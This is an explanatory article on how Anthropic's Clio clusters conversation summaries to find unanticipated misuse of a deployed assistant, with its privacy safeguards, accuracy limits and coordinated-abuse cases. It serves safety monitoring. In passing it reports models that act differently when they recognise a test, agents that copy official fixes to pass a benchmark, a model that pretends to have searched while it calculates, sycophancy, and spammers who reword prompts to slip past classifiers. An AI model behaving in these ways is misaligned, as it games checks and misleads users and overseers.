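# Finding unanticipated harms in deployed AI systems by clustering usage, and the limits of automated review

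## What safety monitoring looks for and what it misses

Safety monitoring of a deployed AI system means checking what people ask it and what it does in response, so that the company running it can find and stop harmful use. Most monitoring starts from a list of forbidden uses, such as fraud or malware, for which the company builds tests and filters. A harm missing from the list can pass every filter. One way to look for such harms is to have a model summarize many conversations and group the summaries by similarity, so that analysts can search the groups, or clusters, for harmful uses the list left out.

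The best documented system of this kind is Clio, which the AI company Anthropic built to study how people use its assistant, Claude. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system and reports its first results, which come from 2024 models. Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights in August 2026, according to a notice on its announcement post, *Clio* (Anthropic, 2024).

### The safety stack

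Clustering is one of several layers of protection that together make up a safety stack. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the company's stack in some detail. Suppose a user asks Claude to take over a web browser and post the same advertisement on several hundred forums.

Some safeguards are in place before the user types anything. A usage policy states which uses are prohibited. Training teaches the model to decline many of them, so Claude may refuse to post the advertisements. Staff also test each model before release. When Anthropic tested its computer use tool, which lets Claude operate a desktop, it found that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam. Before the launch, it built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

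Safety classifiers check conversations as they happen. Each is a model that detects one specified kind of harmful content in a request, a reply or a whole conversation, and Anthropic can run several at once. If one detects likely spam, for example, the system can steer the reply by adding instructions to the system prompt (the standing text that Claude receives before the user's message). In a narrow set of cases, it can stop the reply altogether. The classifiers have to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, without costing too much or flagging too many harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a production system that, for this reason, uses a first check that takes little compute, followed by a stronger one.

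The remaining layers work after the fact. Staff investigate patterns of violations and can warn the user or close the account. Anthropic also runs slower monitoring that looks beyond single prompts: clustering with Clio, summaries of one account's activity over time, and threat intelligence, in which investigators compare the company's own data with outside reports about known attackers. Our advertiser might get past the refusal training and the classifiers and still lose the account a week later.

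### Why tests and classifiers need someone to name the harm

Developers test models before release mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and with red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Tamkin and colleagues write that such methods "can only test for issues we think to look for." *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) adds that a test suite is finite, while the population of real users keeps changing.

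Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI add in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that developers usually pick test prompts because they are difficult or hostile, so the results are a poor guide to how often a failure will occur in ordinary use. Models can also often tell a test from real use. In the OpenAI study, a detector built on GPT-5.2 labeled at least 98.9% of that model's transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of its real conversations. A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test will produce misleadingly reassuring results.

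Classifiers also depend on somebody specifying a harm in advance, because their builders train or prompt them with examples or descriptions of it. A capable general model given no list of harms can miss one too. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes AI agents working on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, some of which found the official fix in the project's recorded history and copied it. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to judge one such action, the model called it "a routine investigation step." It recognized the same action as a problem after reading a report of the exploit. This is a single demonstration, and Zhong and colleagues do not claim that model judges will stay unreliable, only that nobody can count on a judge to catch a category of misbehavior that its prompt does not mention.

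### Known harms, known unknowns and unknown unknowns

It helps to sort harms by how much the provider knew about them beforehand.

A known harm is one that the provider has named and built a check for. Images of child sexual abuse are the clearest case. Companies compare a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each uploaded image with databases of confirmed abuse images. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 child safety reports to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for such reports (Anthropic, 2026). Hash matching accounted for 12,614 of them, and a classifier that looks for abuse images not yet in any database accounted for another 2,018.

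A known unknown is a risk that the provider can name but has not measured. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made ChatGPT markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had discussed this risk for some time, but it acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that no test in its release process tracked it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because its existing measurements looked good. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

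An unknown unknown is a harm or use that the provider did not anticipate, so no test or filter for it exists. One example is what Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 used its web browsing tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. Nobody had been tracking this behavior before the release. The deception is minor, but it is so specific that a test author would have been unlikely to think of testing for it.

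The same study shows that some unknown unknowns can be found before release. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, had a newer model write the next reply, and ran an automated audit of the results for any new kind of misbehavior. In retrospect, they found that this audit would have caught calculator hacking before release. It would have worked because it started from real use and wasn't limited to known problems. The researchers describe the evidence as limited because it rests on one fairly common behavior, and they note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of one million.

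Writers use these terms differently. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses "known unknowns" for emerging risks that may become apparent only after release. Many of these would be unknown unknowns under the definitions above.

### The term in machine learning

The phrase "unknown unknowns" came into machine learning from a remark by Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defense secretary, and at first had a narrower meaning. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) used it for cases where a classifier is confident and wrong, such as when a firm wants to keep advertisements off web pages with hate speech and the classifier confidently mislabels a page. The usual way to find a classifier's mistakes was to check the pages it was least sure about, which finds known unknowns but skips the confident errors.

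The researchers instead paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to find those errors. Workers submitted web pages that they thought the classifier would get wrong and earned up to 50 cents for each success, with higher rewards for mistakes in which the classifier had been more confident. For hate speech, 27% of the submitted pages exposed an error, compared with 9% of pages in a conventional sample spread across confidence levels. The classifier had been completely confident in a quarter of the errors that the workers found. The errors also followed patterns that a new model could learn, which suggested that the classifier was failing on whole categories of content rather than on isolated pages.

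Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, built an automatic search on that regularity. They imagined a classifier whose training pictures contained only black dogs and only white or brown cats. It can separate the two by color alone, so it will confidently label a white dog as a cat, and it will do so for nearly every white dog. Their method has two steps:

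1. It divides the classifier's confident predictions into groups with similar features and similar confidence, and attaches a short readable description to each group.
2. It draws one case at a time from a group and asks a person for the true label. A discovered error earns one point, less a charge for the cost of asking. The next case comes from the group with the best sum of average score so far and a bonus for uncertainty, which favors groups that the search has sampled little.

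Most of the search's questions therefore go to groups where errors are turning up, but some still go to neglected groups. This earlier method resembles clustering conversations and inspecting the clusters, and both depend on failures being similar to one another. If failures were spread evenly across groups, grouping would do no better than picking cases at random.

In both of these studies, though, somebody had already fixed the question (is this hate speech? is this a dog?), and the person answering only had to supply the correct label. The use of an AI assistant may not fit any existing category, so an analyst who finds an unfamiliar pattern has to work out what it is and then decide whether it is harmful.

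### The two gaps

Clustering and related methods are meant to catch two kinds of harm that other monitoring misses. These are harms that nobody specified, as already described, and harms that are invisible in any single interaction.

Sumers and colleagues illustrate this with a click farm, an operation that produces fake clicks on online advertisements so that advertisers pay for interest that does not exist. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be a developer testing a page or may be running a click farm. The request and the click are the same in both cases, but the pattern across thousands of requests reveals the fraud.

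A conventional classifier has trouble here because it scores each interaction separately, and monitoring systems then combine the scores into something like a violation rate for each user. If a thousand clicks each score close to zero, their average is also close to zero. The evidence is in what the clicks have in common, which the scores don't capture. Better training examples would not help much, because nothing is wrong with any individual click.

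These gaps are separate. A provider could have advertising fraud on its list of harms and still miss a click farm, while a harm that nobody thought of may be plain to anyone who reads the one conversation where it occurs. Providers have published little about how they look for harms they haven't anticipated. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies, and 9 of them got 10% or less for describing an internal process to identify new areas of risk. The scores cover only the published frameworks, so a company may do more in practice.

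### Why people cannot simply read the traffic

Tamkin and colleagues give several reasons why having people read the conversations does not work. Even in 2024, users sent millions of messages a day, more than any team could read. Many of those messages contain private or commercial information that users did not expect a stranger to see. The work is also hard on reviewers because it is repetitive and sometimes distressing.

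Reading a random sample would reduce all three problems, but it runs into the rarity of what the reviewers want to find. Attenberg and colleagues worked through a case in which one web page in a thousand contains hate speech and a classifier is right 95% of the time, on hateful and harmless pages alike. Out of 20,000 pages, the counts come out like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
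| Hate speech | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Harmless | 999 | 18,981 | 19,980 |
| Total | 1,018 | 18,982 | 20,000 |

The 999 harmless pages that the classifier flagged are false positives, and the one hateful page it missed is a false negative. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 19 out of 1,018, or just under 2%. Recall is the share of real cases that the classifier flags, here 19 out of 20, or 95%. A classifier that sounds accurate can be wrong about almost everything it flags because harmless pages are so much more common. A person looking for the hateful page it missed would have to read about 20,000 pages on average.

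False positives are also easier to discover than false negatives, because people who lose an account by mistake can complain. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. In the previous half-year, it banned 1.45 million accounts and reversed 1,700 bans (Anthropic, 2026). These totals cover bans for every reason, including use from unsupported regions, and many wrongly banned users may never appeal, so they are a poor measure of any one classifier, though they are some evidence of false positives. False negatives produce no appeals, because users whose abuse went unnoticed have no reason to report it. A bank eventually hears about credit card fraud from the cardholder, but an AI provider may have nobody to report the abuse it missed, so it has to search the conversations that its classifiers passed.

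## How conversations are turned into clusters

Clio gives an analyst a few thousand named clusters to search instead of a million conversations. Researchers had already used language models to sort other large collections of text in much the same way. Tamkin and colleagues list two 2024 systems, LLooM and TnT-LLM, among the closest predecessors. Clio was new mainly because it applied the method to the traffic of a major AI assistant, with protections for users' privacy.

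The 2024 version used Claude 3 Haiku, a small, cheap model, to read the individual conversations, and the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet to name and organize the clusters.

### Sampling and screening

A Clio run usually starts with a random sample. Anthropic can sample conversations directly, which gives every conversation the same chance of selection. It can also sample Claude's individual replies and then retrieve the conversations they belong to, which makes conversations with more replies more likely to be selected. If each reply has a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection, a conversation with one reply has the same chance, but a conversation with 40 replies has a chance of 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or about 39 in 1,000.

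Sampling by reply gives long conversations more weight because they contain more replies. This suits a study of what most of Claude's work consists of, whereas sampling by conversation gives short exchanges more weight than their share of that work. Tamkin and colleagues sampled by conversation for their general study of one million conversations from October 2024, and by reply for a comparison of languages that covered about 2.3 million. When Anthropic samples by reply, Clio receives the transcript only up to the latest sampled reply, so it can miss a harmful request made later.

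An analyst can narrow the sample with a screener, a model that reads each conversation and answers a yes-or-no question about it. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic's question was whether the conversation related to US politics, voting, democratic participation or the election, "even if only loosely." Analysts have to name a topic in advance but not a harm, so they can still find harms they didn't anticipate within that topic. The question has to be broad because any conversation that fails the screen is left out of the clusters.

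### Facets and summaries

Clio then extracts facets, which are single attributes of a conversation. Ordinary software can compute some, such as the number of turns. For others, a model answers a question about the conversation, such as which languages it contains, how concerning it is on a scale of 1 to 5, or what the user asked for. The answers to open-ended questions are summaries, which Clio later clusters.

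Claude 3 Haiku had to describe a user's request by completing a sentence that began "The user's overall request for the assistant is to." The description had to be in English, at most two sentences long, and free of names, locations and other identifying details. The model also had to assume neither good nor bad faith and be specific about harmful topics. One sample answer in the prompt describes a user who asked how to make anthrax and an AI system that refused.

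Tamkin and colleagues illustrate the process with WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations. One user wanted a social media caption for a short video titled "Why Your Local Small Business Should Be Using Video Marketing?" The summary described a request for a caption about the benefits of digital marketing for small businesses, which lost the specific reference to video marketing. The loss is harmless here, but Clio forms its clusters from the summaries alone, so a detail left out of a summary cannot affect which cluster the conversation joins.

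The clusters also depend on the question the analyst asks. If the analyst asks about users' prompting style instead of their topic, the same conversations will form different clusters. A question can even produce a pattern that does not exist. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of asking for every user's attitude toward running. Claude might infer from a request for book recommendations that the user prefers to sit still and therefore dislikes running. Similarly, if asked what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in nearly all of them. Anthropic advises researchers to let the model answer that nothing is notable.

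### Embeddings and k-means

Clio next uses the public model all-mpnet-base-v2 to turn each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Each list can be treated as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where summaries with similar meanings are close together. Embedding summaries rather than raw conversations helps because, as *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains, two conversations with similar content can have very different structures.

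An algorithm called k-means then divides the points into k clusters, where k is a number chosen in advance. Each cluster has a center, which is the average of its points. The algorithm tries to make the following total as small as possible:

J = Σⱼ Σ(i in Cⱼ) ‖eᵢ − cⱼ‖²

Here eᵢ is the embedding of summary i, cⱼ is the center of cluster Cⱼ, and ‖eᵢ − cⱼ‖ is the distance between them. J is thus the sum, over all summaries, of the squared distance from each summary to the center of its own cluster. The algorithm begins with k provisional centers and repeats two steps:

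1. It assigns each point to the nearest center.
2. It moves each center to the average of the points assigned to it.

Neither step can increase J, so the clusters eventually stop changing. Different starting centers can still lead to different final clusters.

Suppose embeddings had only one dimension and four summaries lay at 1, 2, 9 and 10. With k = 2, the best clusters are {1, 2} and {9, 10}. Their centers are 1.5 and 9.5, every point is 0.5 from its center, and J = 4 × 0.5² = 1. With k = 1, the center is 5.5 and J rises to 65. With k = 4, J is zero, but each summary is in its own cluster, so no summaries have been grouped together.

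An analyst therefore cannot choose k by minimizing J, since adding clusters always lowers J or leaves it unchanged. Anthropic adjusts k to the size of the dataset and keeps the values secret, because people could use them to hide coordinated abuse. Its published cost estimate assumes about 100 conversations per cluster. Liu and colleagues used an average of about 150 in their simplified version of Clio.

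Tamkin and colleagues describe the things people ask an AI assistant to do as a continuum rather than separate groups, and say that k-means works surprisingly well for finding neighborhoods within it. But the borders between those neighborhoods are partly arbitrary. Anthropic warns that one topic can be split across several clusters, one cluster can combine several small topics, and two runs on the same data will produce different clusters. It therefore recommends using a classifier with fixed categories to measure how common a behavior is, and using clusters to understand what each category contains.

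Each conversation also belongs to only one cluster. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer chat service, cover more than one topic. If somebody spends most of a conversation on homework and then asks for help with a scam, the conversation may not be placed in a cluster about scams.

### Names and levels

To name each cluster of summaries, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 50 summaries drawn at random from the cluster and the 50 outside it that were closest to its center. It then wrote a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words that would distinguish the cluster from its neighbors.

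The outside summaries encourage the model to choose a specific name. The prompt gives "Generate blog spam for gambling websites" as an example of a good one. "Write web content" would also be accurate, but it would fit many innocent clusters and give an analyst no reason to look closer. The WildChat caption request went into a cluster named "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics."

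A large run can produce thousands of clusters, which is still too many to scan comfortably, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. Suppose the hierarchy has L levels, with n_base clusters at the bottom and n_top at the top. The number of clusters shrinks by the same ratio from each level to the next:

nₗ / nₗ₋₁ = (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L−1))

With 1,000 base clusters, 10 top clusters and three levels, the ratio is (10/1,000)^(1/2), or 0.1. Each level has a tenth as many clusters as the one below it, so the hierarchy goes from 1,000 clusters to 100 and then to 10. These numbers are targets, and the prompts allow Claude to create between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many clusters.

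Clio builds each new level in five steps:

1. It embeds the names and descriptions of the existing clusters and uses k-means to form neighborhoods of about 40 clusters each. The full list might be too long for Claude to read at once. With 1,000 base clusters, there would be about 25 neighborhoods.
2. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighborhood. It also sees the nearest clusters outside the neighborhood, so that topics on a border are neither missed nor counted twice.
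3. Claude merges proposals from different neighborhoods that mean nearly the same thing.
4. Claude assigns every existing cluster to the category that fits best. Clio shuffles the list of categories each time, so that their order does not bias the choice.
5. Claude renames each category to match the clusters it received.

The caption cluster went into a middle-level category named "Create and optimize diverse social media content across platforms." That category went under "Develop digital marketing strategies and content for diverse business needs."

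Some top-level names are much vaguer. Two other WildChat conversations, one about philosophical concepts of reality and one about reducing the computing power needed to train a language model, fell under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields." An analyst looking for unfamiliar misuse would learn almost nothing from that name and have to open the levels below it.

When Claude creates or merges categories, its prompts also favor names that reveal harm, with clusters that clearly describe harmful behavior "slightly preferred." This makes harmful activity easier to find, but Anthropic acknowledges that it also makes some names sound worse than the conversations they cover. For example, Claude might label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice."

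### Four layers of privacy protection

A system that summarizes private conversations could expose their contents to the people who read the results. Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly. It includes anything that could identify a person, but also anything that could identify a small organization or community, such as a business with 15 employees. When Anthropic uses Clio for research, four layers protect this information:

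1. The model that summarizes conversations has instructions to leave out private details.
2. Clio keeps a cluster only if it contains enough conversations from enough different accounts.
3. The model that describes clusters is also supposed to leave out private details.
4. Another model, the privacy auditor, reads the finished descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

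Safety runs omit the size thresholds and the audit, and authorized staff can link their results to individual accounts.

To measure the effect of these layers, the researchers applied the privacy auditor to a sample of 5,000 conversations at three stages. The auditor scores text from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, which counts as private, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries. Almost all the cluster descriptions scored 5, a few scored 4 and none scored lower. The auditor is itself a model and could have missed private information, so these scores don't prove that the descriptions contained none.

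Outside researchers have since found weaknesses in some of the layers. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, gave Claude models Clio's published summarization prompt and simulated requests to paraphrase a short text that mentioned a person. When the person had a common American first name, the name remained in 7.6% of summaries. Most of these failures involved names that are also places, such as Austin and Virginia. For rare names that resemble those of places, companies, minerals or similar things, the rate was 3.9%, but it rose to 18.2% when the request included an instruction to keep the name intact.

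These rates are not comparable with the 1.5% above, because every test text contained a name and most real conversations do not. The names also appeared in summaries, which research analysts do not see, rather than in cluster descriptions. But Pham and colleagues noticed that, in the third layer, the published prompt for describing clusters contains no instruction to omit private information, although the paper says that the model receives one.

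*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a local copy of Clio that recovered private medical details from up to 65% of the invented patient conversations it targeted. In a test with Claude models and 100,000 conversations, the figure was only about 2%. The same year, Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from a set of clusters it was about to publish. The researchers could not identify anyone, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project. The audit assumed that an attacker would work only from published results. Anthropic considers other kinds of attack impractical, but Annamalai and colleagues disagree.

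A stronger approach is differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing any one conversation will barely change the likely results. Tamkin and colleagues thought this guarantee was difficult to apply to detailed written descriptions. Liu and colleagues achieved it by adding random noise to the clustering and building each description from a limited set of keywords, but their results lost detail as the privacy settings became stricter. Between the loosest and strictest settings, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300, and the share of topics that matched those of an ordinary Clio-style run fell from 72% to 8%. Losing that many topics would be a serious problem for a provider looking for unfamiliar misuse.

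### How accurate the clusters are

Tamkin and colleagues checked Clio by reviewing the output of each stage by hand and by running the whole pipeline on artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. All results in this table come from 2024 models.

| Measure | Ordinary conversations | Concerning conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate conversation summaries | 93% | 98% |
| Accurate names for base clusters | 99% | 96% |
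| Accurate names for higher-level clusters | 95% | 99% |
| Artificial conversations placed in the correct broad category | 94% | 84% |

Human reviewers read 200 real conversations and judged whether each summary was accurate. Half were a random sample, and half were conversations that Anthropic's automated safety tools had flagged as possibly harmful. Overall, 96% of the summaries were accurate. The rate was 93% in one group and 98% in the other, but with only 100 conversations in each, the difference could be chance. Most mistakes occurred in long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the requests. When a conversation included harmful requests, the model tended to keep those and omit the others, which is better for safety monitoring than omitting the harmful ones.

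Reviewers then checked 5,904 conversations in 183 clusters. On average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. Many of these errors were subtle, such as placing a request to analyze a stock in a cluster about business case studies. Inaccurate names for clusters of flagged conversations usually described the type of harm too generally.

The artificial conversations tested all the stages together, which matters because an error in a summary can carry through to the cluster. The researchers wrote 20 broad categories of ordinary requests, such as financial planning, and 18 categories of concerning ones, such as questions about making illegal drugs. A version of Claude trained only to be helpful divided each category into narrower topics. Claude then wrote opening requests that varied in length, tone and language, and continued each conversation as if talking to a real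 user. This produced 19,476 ordinary conversations and 19,488 concerning ones.

Clio summarized and clustered these conversations without access to their original categories. Claude then matched each base cluster to one of those categories, and the researchers counted how many conversations ended up in the category they came from. Among ordinary conversations, 94% were placed in the correct category, compared with the 5% expected from random guessing.

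The 84% accuracy on concerning conversations is more relevant to safety, and it means that roughly 3,100 of them ended up in the wrong category. Tamkin and colleagues suggest several reasons. Claude may have been evasive when it summarized harmful material and when it wrote the artificial conversations, which would have made those conversations less realistic. Some categories also overlapped. For instance, a conversation about a false cure might fit under conspiracy theories or pseudoscientific health advice.

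Accuracy varied little by language. It ranged from 92.7% for Georgian to 95.4% for English across 15 languages, with roughly 1,300 ordinary conversations in each. It was close to 94% for less widely spoken languages such as Armenian and Catalan. These figures do not cover the concerning conversations.

The test was easier than the real task because Claude had a list of the correct categories when it sorted the base clusters. A provider looking for harms it hasn't anticipated has no such list. In a separate test, the researchers let Clio create its own categories and found most of them sensible. For requests about cheating at school or university, the largest category was "assist with academic cheating and avoiding detection." But many questions about geopolitics went into a category that combined explanations of complex topics with technical support. A small, unfamiliar kind of misuse could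 easily go unnoticed in a category like that.

*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), a later study of real Claude conversations, compared two ways of matching Claude's use to a standard list of occupational tasks. One matched individual conversations to tasks, and the other matched whole Clio clusters. The results were similar for broad questions, such as which groups of occupations used AI most. This provides some support for using clusters to describe large patterns, but little support for using them to describe small ones.

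Anthropic was still citing the 2024 accuracy figures in August 2026, but in its guidance for outside researchers it cautions that the figures apply only to questions about a conversation's topic. In the 2024 work, Anthropic did not validate clusters based on judgments about Claude's behavior or the user's emotions, so those clusters may not be as accurate.

The guidance came from a pilot program that Anthropic (2026) ran with researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each group designed its own questions and received results from about 250,000 conversations. Small differences in a question's wording could put conversations into misleading categories, and these errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying conversations, so the researchers first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers. Some questions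 that worked well on WildChat's mostly casual and creative conversations still failed on Claude's traffic. Anthropic withheld all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had made them misleading.

### Cost and independent versions

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that Clio could process 100,000 conversations for $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each, assuming an average conversation was 1,000 tokens long. Reading and summarizing the conversations with Claude 3 Haiku cost $45.00, naming the clusters cost $3.75, and building the hierarchy cost six cents. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 5,000 hours to read the same conversations.

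The estimate for naming clusters appears to contain an error. It allows for one million input tokens, but 1,000 clusters with 100 summaries each, at 100 tokens per summary, would require ten million. Correcting this raises the total cost to about $76, based on 2024 prices and only one extracted summary per conversation. A provider could still afford to run the analysis often.

Anthropic published Clio's prompts but, according to Liu and colleagues, not its code, so others have had to write their own versions. *Kura* is an open-source reproduction of the pipeline. In *Local LLM Version of Anthropic's Hierarchical Conversation Clusterer*, Phylliida (2025) released a version for models that run on a user's own hardware and applied it to about 400,000 conversations with Qwen 3 8B, a small model with downloadable weights. A company could therefore search its own traffic this way without Anthropic's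 models or permission.

Liu and colleagues used their simplified version of Clio as a baseline for testing differential privacy, and their measurement was less favorable than Anthropic's. A model rated how well each cluster's description summarized individual conversations in that cluster, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). The average was below 1.4, both with and without the privacy guarantee, partly because each description had to cover about 150 conversations and could not include much of what any one user had said. An analyst can use the descriptions to decide which clusters to open, but has to read further to learn what happened in a particular conversation.

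## How analysts find unexpected misuse in the clusters

An analyst who searches Clio's clusters for unexpected misuse has no list of harms to check them against. Tamkin and colleagues designed the interface for what information scientists call exploratory search, in which a person starts with a broad question and uses each result to choose the next question. The analyst begins with an overview, opens a cluster that looks odd, and often runs a new analysis on that part of the traffic alone.

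### From the overview to a suspicious cluster

Clio displays the same clusters in two ways. The tree view lists the hierarchy, so an analyst can start from a few dozen broad categories and work down. The map view spreads the clusters over a flat surface, using an algorithm called UMAP to reduce each embedding to two coordinates while keeping similar conversations as close together as possible. Popular subjects form connected regions, and less common ones often sit apart like islands. Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats*, an article based on interviews with Clio's developers in December 2024, describes these islands as a good place to look for unexpected uses. An island is not suspicious in itself, since harmless requests, such as those for crossword hints, could also form one.

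The analyst can color the map by any facet. Coloring it by refusals highlights requests that Claude refused, both harmful ones and harmless ones that it misclassified. Coloring by growth highlights clusters that have grown recently, perhaps because of a news event or a new group of automated accounts. Coloring by concern score, the model's 1-to-5 rating of each conversation, highlights conversations that look harmful when read individually.

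None of these colors is sure to pick out a group of accounts that make harmless-looking requests in bulk. Claude has no reason to refuse such requests, and their concern scores will probably be low. The analyst has to notice something else, such as a cluster that is surprisingly large for its subject. Tamkin and colleagues give the example of an analyst who zooms in on writing tasks, sees a big cluster named "Formulaic content generation for SEO," and flags it for review. (SEO, or search engine optimization, means writing web pages so that they rank higher in Google.)

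When the analyst selects a cluster, a sidebar breaks it down by other facets, such as language or length, and shows how these have changed over time. Staff with permission can also read example conversations through a feature called traces.

Analysts can recognize some misuse almost immediately from a cluster's name, such as "incite hateful behavior," which Anthropic prohibits. But names can also be misleading. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public dataset from a website where visitors compare chatbots, they found a large cluster named "Generate extreme sexual, hateful, and abusive content." They counted its prompts among the many on that site that tested what the models could and would do.

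If a cluster still looks suspicious, the analyst can run Clio again on a narrower set of conversations. Suppose 1% of conversations concern elections. A random sample of one million would contain about 10,000 of them, or roughly 100 clusters of 100 conversations each. If the analyst instead screens ten million conversations for elections, about 100,000 will remain, enough for 1,000 clusters. A scheme hidden in a broad cluster the first time may then get its own. The analyst can also group the same conversations by a different feature, such as how users phrased their requests rather than what they wanted.

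### How safety runs differ from research runs

Anthropic uses Clio both to study how people use Claude and to enforce its rules. Tamkin and colleagues describe different settings for the two purposes, as of 2024:

| | Research runs | Safety runs |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of accounts and conversations per cluster | Yes | No |
| Privacy audit of cluster descriptions | Yes | No |
| Results traceable to accounts | No | Yes |
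| Who can see the results | Staff outside the secure environment can see the clusters | A small number of authorized staff |
| Traffic covered | Free and Pro conversations on Claude.ai | The same, plus some traffic from developers who connect their own software to Claude |

In a safety run, a minimum cluster size could hide a fraud scheme that uses four accounts, and the privacy audit could remove the description of a harassment campaign against a specific person. If staff could not trace a cluster to accounts, they might discover a spam operation but be unable to stop it.

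Safety runs therefore expose more about users, so Anthropic restricts who can see their results. When a cluster looks suspicious, designated members of the Trust and Safety team, which enforces the usage policy, can read flagged conversations in a secure environment. Both kinds of run exclude certain customers, such as trusted organizations whose agreements bar Anthropic from retaining their data.

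### Three cases of coordinated abuse

Tamkin and colleagues describe three cases from 2024 in which a cluster led Anthropic to remove accounts.

A large cluster of requests for search keywords exposed the search-engine spam network in late September, according to Tamkin and colleagues. The requests came from many accounts but were about the same topic, and the cluster was one of the islands on the map. The Trust and Safety team investigated the accounts and found that they were automated, used similar prompts and were coordinated to produce spam with the free version of Claude. Anthropic removed the network.

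No single conversation in that cluster broke the rules. Miles McCain, one of Clio's developers, told Platformer that there is nothing wrong with generating keywords for your own blog. It becomes abuse when someone does it for free across a great many accounts.

Platformer presents the network as an example of the "unknown unknowns" that Clio is meant to find, but Anthropic already knew about spam. It had lists of words that spammers often use and classifiers trained to recognize their requests, and these spammers had apparently worded their prompts to get past both. The case is good evidence that clustering can reveal a harm invisible in any single interaction, but weaker evidence that it finds kinds of harm nobody has named.

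In the role-play case, analysts found a large cluster of sexually explicit conversations from many accounts, all built on the same complex prompt template. An investigation found that the accounts were coordinated and systematically breaking the rules, and Anthropic removed them. A single conversation would have revealed a violation, because Anthropic prohibits sexually explicit content, but not the coordination. The coordination mattered because Anthropic generally does not remove an account over one such violation. Tamkin and colleagues state that it removed these accounts for their coordinated behavior rather than for the content.

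The resale case began with a large amount of traffic from several accounts that appeared to violate policies. Investigators found that the account holders were selling access to Claude without permission, and Anthropic removed them too. A reseller's customer may ask for the same things as anybody else, so a single conversation would probably not reveal the resale. Clustering may not have been essential, since counting messages per account would also have picked out a few very busy accounts.

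Clio's advantage over simpler tools is clearer when wording varies. Tamkin and colleagues report that several of these attempts used formats that a text-matching search would have missed. Clio grouped the conversations together because it compares their meaning.

Anthropic chose to publish these three successes. It did not report how many accounts each network contained, or how many other suspicious clusters turned out to be innocent, so we cannot tell from these cases how often such an investigation finds misuse.

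### Two planned watches

Anthropic also used Clio at times when it expected new kinds of misuse but could not say what they would be.

In October 2024, Anthropic released an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a desktop computer. Staff used Claude to find conversations involving computer use, then ran Clio on a large sample of them. According to Tamkin and colleagues, the results helped the Trust and Safety team improve its safeguards, better understand the harms of computer use, and take action against accounts.

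Anthropic also told Platformer that Clio was identifying capabilities that might not have been apparent before the launch. Neither account names one. The watch was evidently useful to the staff who ran it, but there is no public example of a new harm that it uncovered. Anthropic had already found the spam risk in testing before the launch. (Anthropic later began to summarize computer use account by account as well.)

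For the 2024 US elections, staff selected conversations using the broad screening question about politics and voting. Some of the resulting clusters were clearly benign, such as "Analyze and explain U.S. political system and processes." Others looked worrying enough to investigate. Staff often ran Clio again, then did a limited reading of conversations and, if warranted, removed accounts.

Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reports that election-related activity made up less than 0.5% of use across the company's products, rising to just over 1% in the weeks before the US vote. In about two-thirds of the election-related conversations, users asked Claude to explain political systems, policies and events or to analyze political data. In a smaller share, they asked it to translate election information or write educational material about democracy.

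Anthropic learned something new about ordinary use from this, but the misuse was mostly familiar. Most of the activity it removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its usage policy already prohibited. The company had also run more than a dozen rounds of election-related testing with outside experts. Clustering gave it another way to find people breaking a known rule. Over the year, Anthropic took about 100 election-related enforcement actions worldwide, including warnings and some bans for repeat violators, but it does not say how many began with a cluster.

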